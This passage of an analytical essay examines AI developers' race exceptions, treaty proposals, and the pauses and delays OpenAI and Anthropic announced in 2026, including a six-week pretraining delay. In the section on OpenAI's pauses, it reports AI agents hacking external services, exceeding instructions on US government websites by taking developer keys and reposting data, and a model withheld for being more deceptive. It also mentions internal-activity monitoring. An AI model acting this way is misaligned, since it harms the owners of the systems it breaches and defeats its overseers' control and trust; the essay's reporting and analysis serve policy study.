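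"International Agreements on AI Safety" (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, describes a milder proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers above a computing threshold would have to pass audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. A rival's progress would neither start nor end a pause. States could join before agreeing on how soon the danger will arrive, which is also the appeal of companies' if-then commitments. The proposal depends on the institutes staying independent even when they want to stop a model developed by a company their own government favours.

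States have already signed one AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how capable AI may become. A party can leave on about three months' notice without giving a reason, but would seldom need to, because the convention does not cover national defence and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. A government under pressure to race could therefore exempt a project by classifying it as defence or national security.

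## What companies have done under competitive pressure

By early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have formally invoked a race exception. OpenAI's clause requires it to announce any adjustment, and its main safety announcements that year described stronger safeguards. In its July policy, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones continue, had "not yet arisen".

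This silence is weaker evidence about Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon than about Anthropic and OpenAI, because only the last two have a reported duty to disclose that a rival affected a decision. Any of the other four could have chosen a weaker safeguard because a comparable model was already available, and outsiders would have seen only an ordinary risk assessment. OpenAI could have done much the same through its estimate of "baseline risk".

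### Rewriting a policy instead of invoking it

Anthropic published five versions of its safety policy between February and July 2026, and the first dropped its promise to pause even if others did not. The company said it was responding to what other developers might do, but it removed the commitment instead of invoking an exception to it. Invoking an exception would have meant admitting that it was departing from its standard, and would have left that standard in place to return to.

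A count of invocations can therefore make a company that rewrites its policy look better than one that openly invokes its exception. If Tarn lowers its safeguards three times in a year and invokes its exception each time, it makes three public admissions, whereas rewriting its policy each time would let it claim that it has never broken or suspended a promise.

Counting rewrites would not work either, because some add restrictions. Anthropic's April changes gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand outside reviews. In July, Anthropic stopped guaranteeing that all staff with regular clearance would see a fully unredacted Risk Report, and instead guaranteed access to at least 200 employees. It explained that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. This is a reasonable concern, but employees who can read the full report are the people most likely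 to notice an argument about rivals that the public version leaves out.

OpenAI's planned rewrite seems to add requirements. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

### Anthropic's finding of November 10

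Anthropic told investors in a filing on November 10 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Zinner notes that in an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The threshold requires AI progress at double the normal rate, which Anthropic defines as two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the effective scale of training grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

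METR had given the finding some outside support five days earlier. In "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026", it used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR's measure differs from Anthropic's, which covers AI capabilities as a whole and compares their rate of improvement with the fastest pace over at least three generations of models.

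METR also judged that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration. This is a serious complaint because since February Anthropic has asked the public to rely on such reports in place of its earlier promise to pause. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but the redactions also make it harder for rivals to tell how close Anthropic is to automating its research.

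One consequence of the finding is that Anthropic must, whatever its rivals do, get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic does not think Claude Mythos 5.2 has reached that level, so the duty will probably begin with a later model.

### Was Anthropic in the lead?

Some of Anthropic's commitments depended on its rivals. Outsiders can only infer from public evidence whether those commitments required the company to hold back after the finding, and the evidence from November suggests that they did not.

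Anthropic's duty as leader begins only when there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. On November 11, "The Epoch Brief" reported that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days earlier, had scored a record 174 on the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. The previous high was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had found that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead represented about four months of progress, or two if the pace had since doubled. On November 17, Epoch reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record, which ended Anthropic's measurable lead after about a week.

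Scores for released models are imperfect evidence, because the index does not measure whether a model can automate research and either company may have a better model that it has not released. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so it can't show how close rivals are. But the commitment requires clear evidence that rivals are not close, and a tie suggests that they are. OpenAI had also cited "rapid progress in our internal research" in August as a reason for new precautions. Anthropic would have struggled to show that it was safely ahead even in the week when it held the record.

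Anthropic must also hold back if every competitor near this level can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. OpenAI could hardly have made that argument. In its September guidelines, it called full safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) an "aspirational north star". By then it had halted training twice after its models misbehaved.

Anthropic has a weaker duty to try to match a rival's safeguard if it is clearly better than its own and costs about as much. OpenAI has described one possible example in unusual detail, a new monitoring system that checks a model's internal activity at every step of output. The system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying and uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Only Anthropic could say whether OpenAI's system is better than its own.

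Anthropic has no duty to pause in the remaining case, where a close rival has unproven safeguards, but it still delayed its next model.

### What the companies held back

OpenAI and Anthropic restrained themselves several times in 2026, and in each case the reason they gave concerned their own models.

| When | Company | What it held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | The model's hacking ability |
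| July and August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face break-in |
| August | OpenAI | Development of Astra | Tests that could not rule out Critical cyber capability |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | Agents exceeding their instructions on government websites |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |
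| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | A higher standard for security and alignment |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Misuse filters that needed improvement |

The August slowdown of Astra is the best example of a framework working as intended. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. This is the if-then pattern that METR had promoted in 2023, and OpenAI did not claim an exception on the grounds that a rival was being careless.

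OpenAI's other pauses followed failures. In the July incident, the models hacked four services besides Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) described one case in which agents found developer keys to Department of Education data, and another in which they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI paused training within hours of the disclosure and expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

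Two days later, Reuters reported in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do. Releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November put OpenAI back among the leaders, so dropping the earlier model may have delayed the company by only a few weeks.

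Anthropic's delay is unusual because nothing had gone wrong. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes in full the passage in which Dario Amodei announced it on November 30. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than the company had at the time, so it put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Lotz reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if necessary. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

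A month earlier, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded from the investor filing that the company would admit embedded evaluators but not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. The six-week delay seems to contradict this, unless it is too short to count as slowing down.

### How much a six-week delay achieves

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a six- to twelve-month lead over Chinese models.

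The AI Futures Project's estimate is far smaller. Lifland reports that in the group's model of AI progress, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying only a pretraining run. Its staff can keep improving algorithms, running experiments and refining existing models, and much of that work will carry over to the next model.

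A much simpler calculation than the group's shows how six weeks can shrink to a few days. Suppose that research advances at a rate of 1 a day with today's models and would advance at 1 + *f* with the help of the next one. Getting that model 42 days late loses 42*f* of progress. At the faster rate, researchers make this up in

42*f* / (1 + *f*) days.

If the next model would speed up research by 5%, delaying it by six weeks would delay the dangerous model by two days. The delay would be about three days at 8% and 14 days at 50%. These figures apply if the dangerous model comes later. If the next model itself turned out to be the dangerous one, the delay would be closer to the full six weeks.

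Amodei and the AI Futures Project could both be right, because he is measuring how far the delay sets Anthropic back in the race and the group is measuring how much time it gives everyone else. But their figures are related. If Anthropic's research carries on almost as usual, the delay sets that research back by much less than six weeks, and the main effect is a later product. A late product can still hurt Anthropic when a rival releases one every month or two.

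Neither number measures progress on Anthropic's stated goals for the delay, which were to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Security work that takes six weeks may prevent a theft without changing when any dangerous capability arrives. The delay should be judged partly by the security and alignment improvements Anthropic can show in January.

The 14-day wait sounds like a smaller concession than the one-time pretraining delay, but it could matter more because it recurs with every major model. It also interrupts the process that the AI Futures Project fears most, in which each model helps to build the next. Anthropic has promised only to try the wait. The group estimates that keeping to it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

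### Did rivals slow down too?

Companies came closest to matching each other's restraint in April. Anthropic announced that it would limit Mythos Preview to selected technology and cybersecurity companies, and two days later Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a cybersecurity product for a small set of partners. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example, but it had already introduced a pilot programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, so it may have been planning a limited release anyway.

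In September, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival developers, according to Bloomberg, as cited in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Two weeks later, after the incidents on government websites, OpenAI paused by itself. Anthropic's delay did not begin until November, when it released Claude Fable 5.2 and briefly took the record. Neither company presented its restraint as a response to the other's.

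Companies also disclosed some of their pauses and delays too late for anyone to respond in kind. OpenAI described its two-week summer pause after it was over, and Amodei disclosed the November delay when it was already under way. When rivals learn of a pause late, the race can continue, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models. A company that wants rivals to reciprocate would do better to announce a pause before it starts and state what would make it longer.

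On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make".

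That sentence contains no race exception. If OpenAI meant it literally, it would stop even if a rival did not. However, OpenAI also argued in the post for shared rules, saying that cautious companies would otherwise fall behind, which is the usual reason for wanting an exception. It complained that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". It did not propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules, so it is impossible to say when the commitment would require OpenAI to act.

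The proposal includes a way to compare models. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He had also published OpenAI's own scores. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word or part of a word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

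Before a company relaxes a safeguard, it needs to establish, among other things, that a rival's model is as capable as its own. A common measure of capability would help. But a developer near a limit would have a reason to make its model look less capable, so someone independent would have to run the test. A prediction score also can't show whether a model will try to escape or whether its filters work.

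OpenAI has said elsewhere that it would seek common standards with other developers "with or without government support". In its post on AI policy, it also promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when to slow or stop development, even if these slowed its own models. As of early December, the two companies had each asked for common limits but had not announced an agreement on any.

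### Other reasons to hold back

The companies may have held back for reasons that had little to do with their safety promises. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI needed to stop its models from attacking other people's computers whether or not it had any competitors. It could expect lawsuits and angry customers if there was another attack. Restraint after an incident does not show that a company would exercise the same restraint as a precaution.

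Governments also pressed for restraint in particular cases. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). But after OpenAI's September pause, the president told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

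Expected regulation could explain some of the timing. Amodei announced the delay about five weeks before a new Congress was due to take office, as calls for restrictions on AI were growing. A company that expects new rules can gain by adopting mild versions first, since legislators may then copy them. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post worried that a six-week delay ending near the start of the new Congress might be a feint. The timing is weak evidence of that, and a company that wanted to impress legislators could have chosen something less damaging to its business than delaying its main product.

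Another commenter asked whether Anthropic had finished one pretraining run and would use the time and computing power for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Outsiders cannot rule this out from the announcement. An evaluator inside the company could test it by comparing the original training schedule with the new one and checking where the staff and computing power went. Anthropic's evaluators from METR may be able to do this. A false claim would also be risky for a company whose shares had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, because investors could sue over it and employees could expose it.

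A shortage of computing power can reduce what a company loses by pausing a training run, because the pause can free chips for paying customers, at least where the same chips can both train models and serve customers. In September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan. Anthropic had enough cash that a late model was no threat to its survival; Mowshowitz reports from its filing that it had $131 billion on hand.

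Amodei openly embraces reputation as a motive. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Other companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it also works on customers and the media. If he is right, restraint spreads partly through self-interest. A company that slows down to attract staff still slows down, but restraint that depends on admiration may end when the public stops paying attention or when holding back means giving up more.

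The competitive pressure may also have eased. A third commenter on the LessWrong post noted that OpenAI's safety problems that autumn had already forced it to slow down by about as much, and suspected that Chinese companies were falling behind as American ones made their models harder to copy. If so, Anthropic paused when it was unlikely to lose its competitive position by doing so. This would fit the logic of its commitments that depend on what competitors do, even though none of them required the delay.

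The same commenter defended Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether. Suppose there is an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. Dropping out then looks like a mistake if Anthropic is sure to win by staying in. If it has only a one-in-four chance of getting there first, staying in raises the chance of a good outcome from 60% to 65%, and the extra pressure on its rivals could easily cancel that gain. The argument also depends on Anthropic's belief that it is the most careful company, and its rivals may believe the same about themselves.

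These motives can't be separated with so few cases, all from two companies and mostly described by those companies. The cases do refute the strongest version of the race argument, that no company can slow down unless the others agree first. OpenAI stopped training twice and withheld a finished model, and it was level with the leader two months later. The cases are much weaker evidence about a year-long pause, or about a company that is falling behind and running out of money.

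Anthropic's decision in January will be more informative than its decision in November. If its security and alignment are still not good enough, it will have to choose between keeping to its new standard and keeping up with competitors. GPT-6.2 Astra already matches its best released model. An extension would be harder to explain as a convenient gap between training runs. If Anthropic starts on time, it could help its case by publishing what it fixed.
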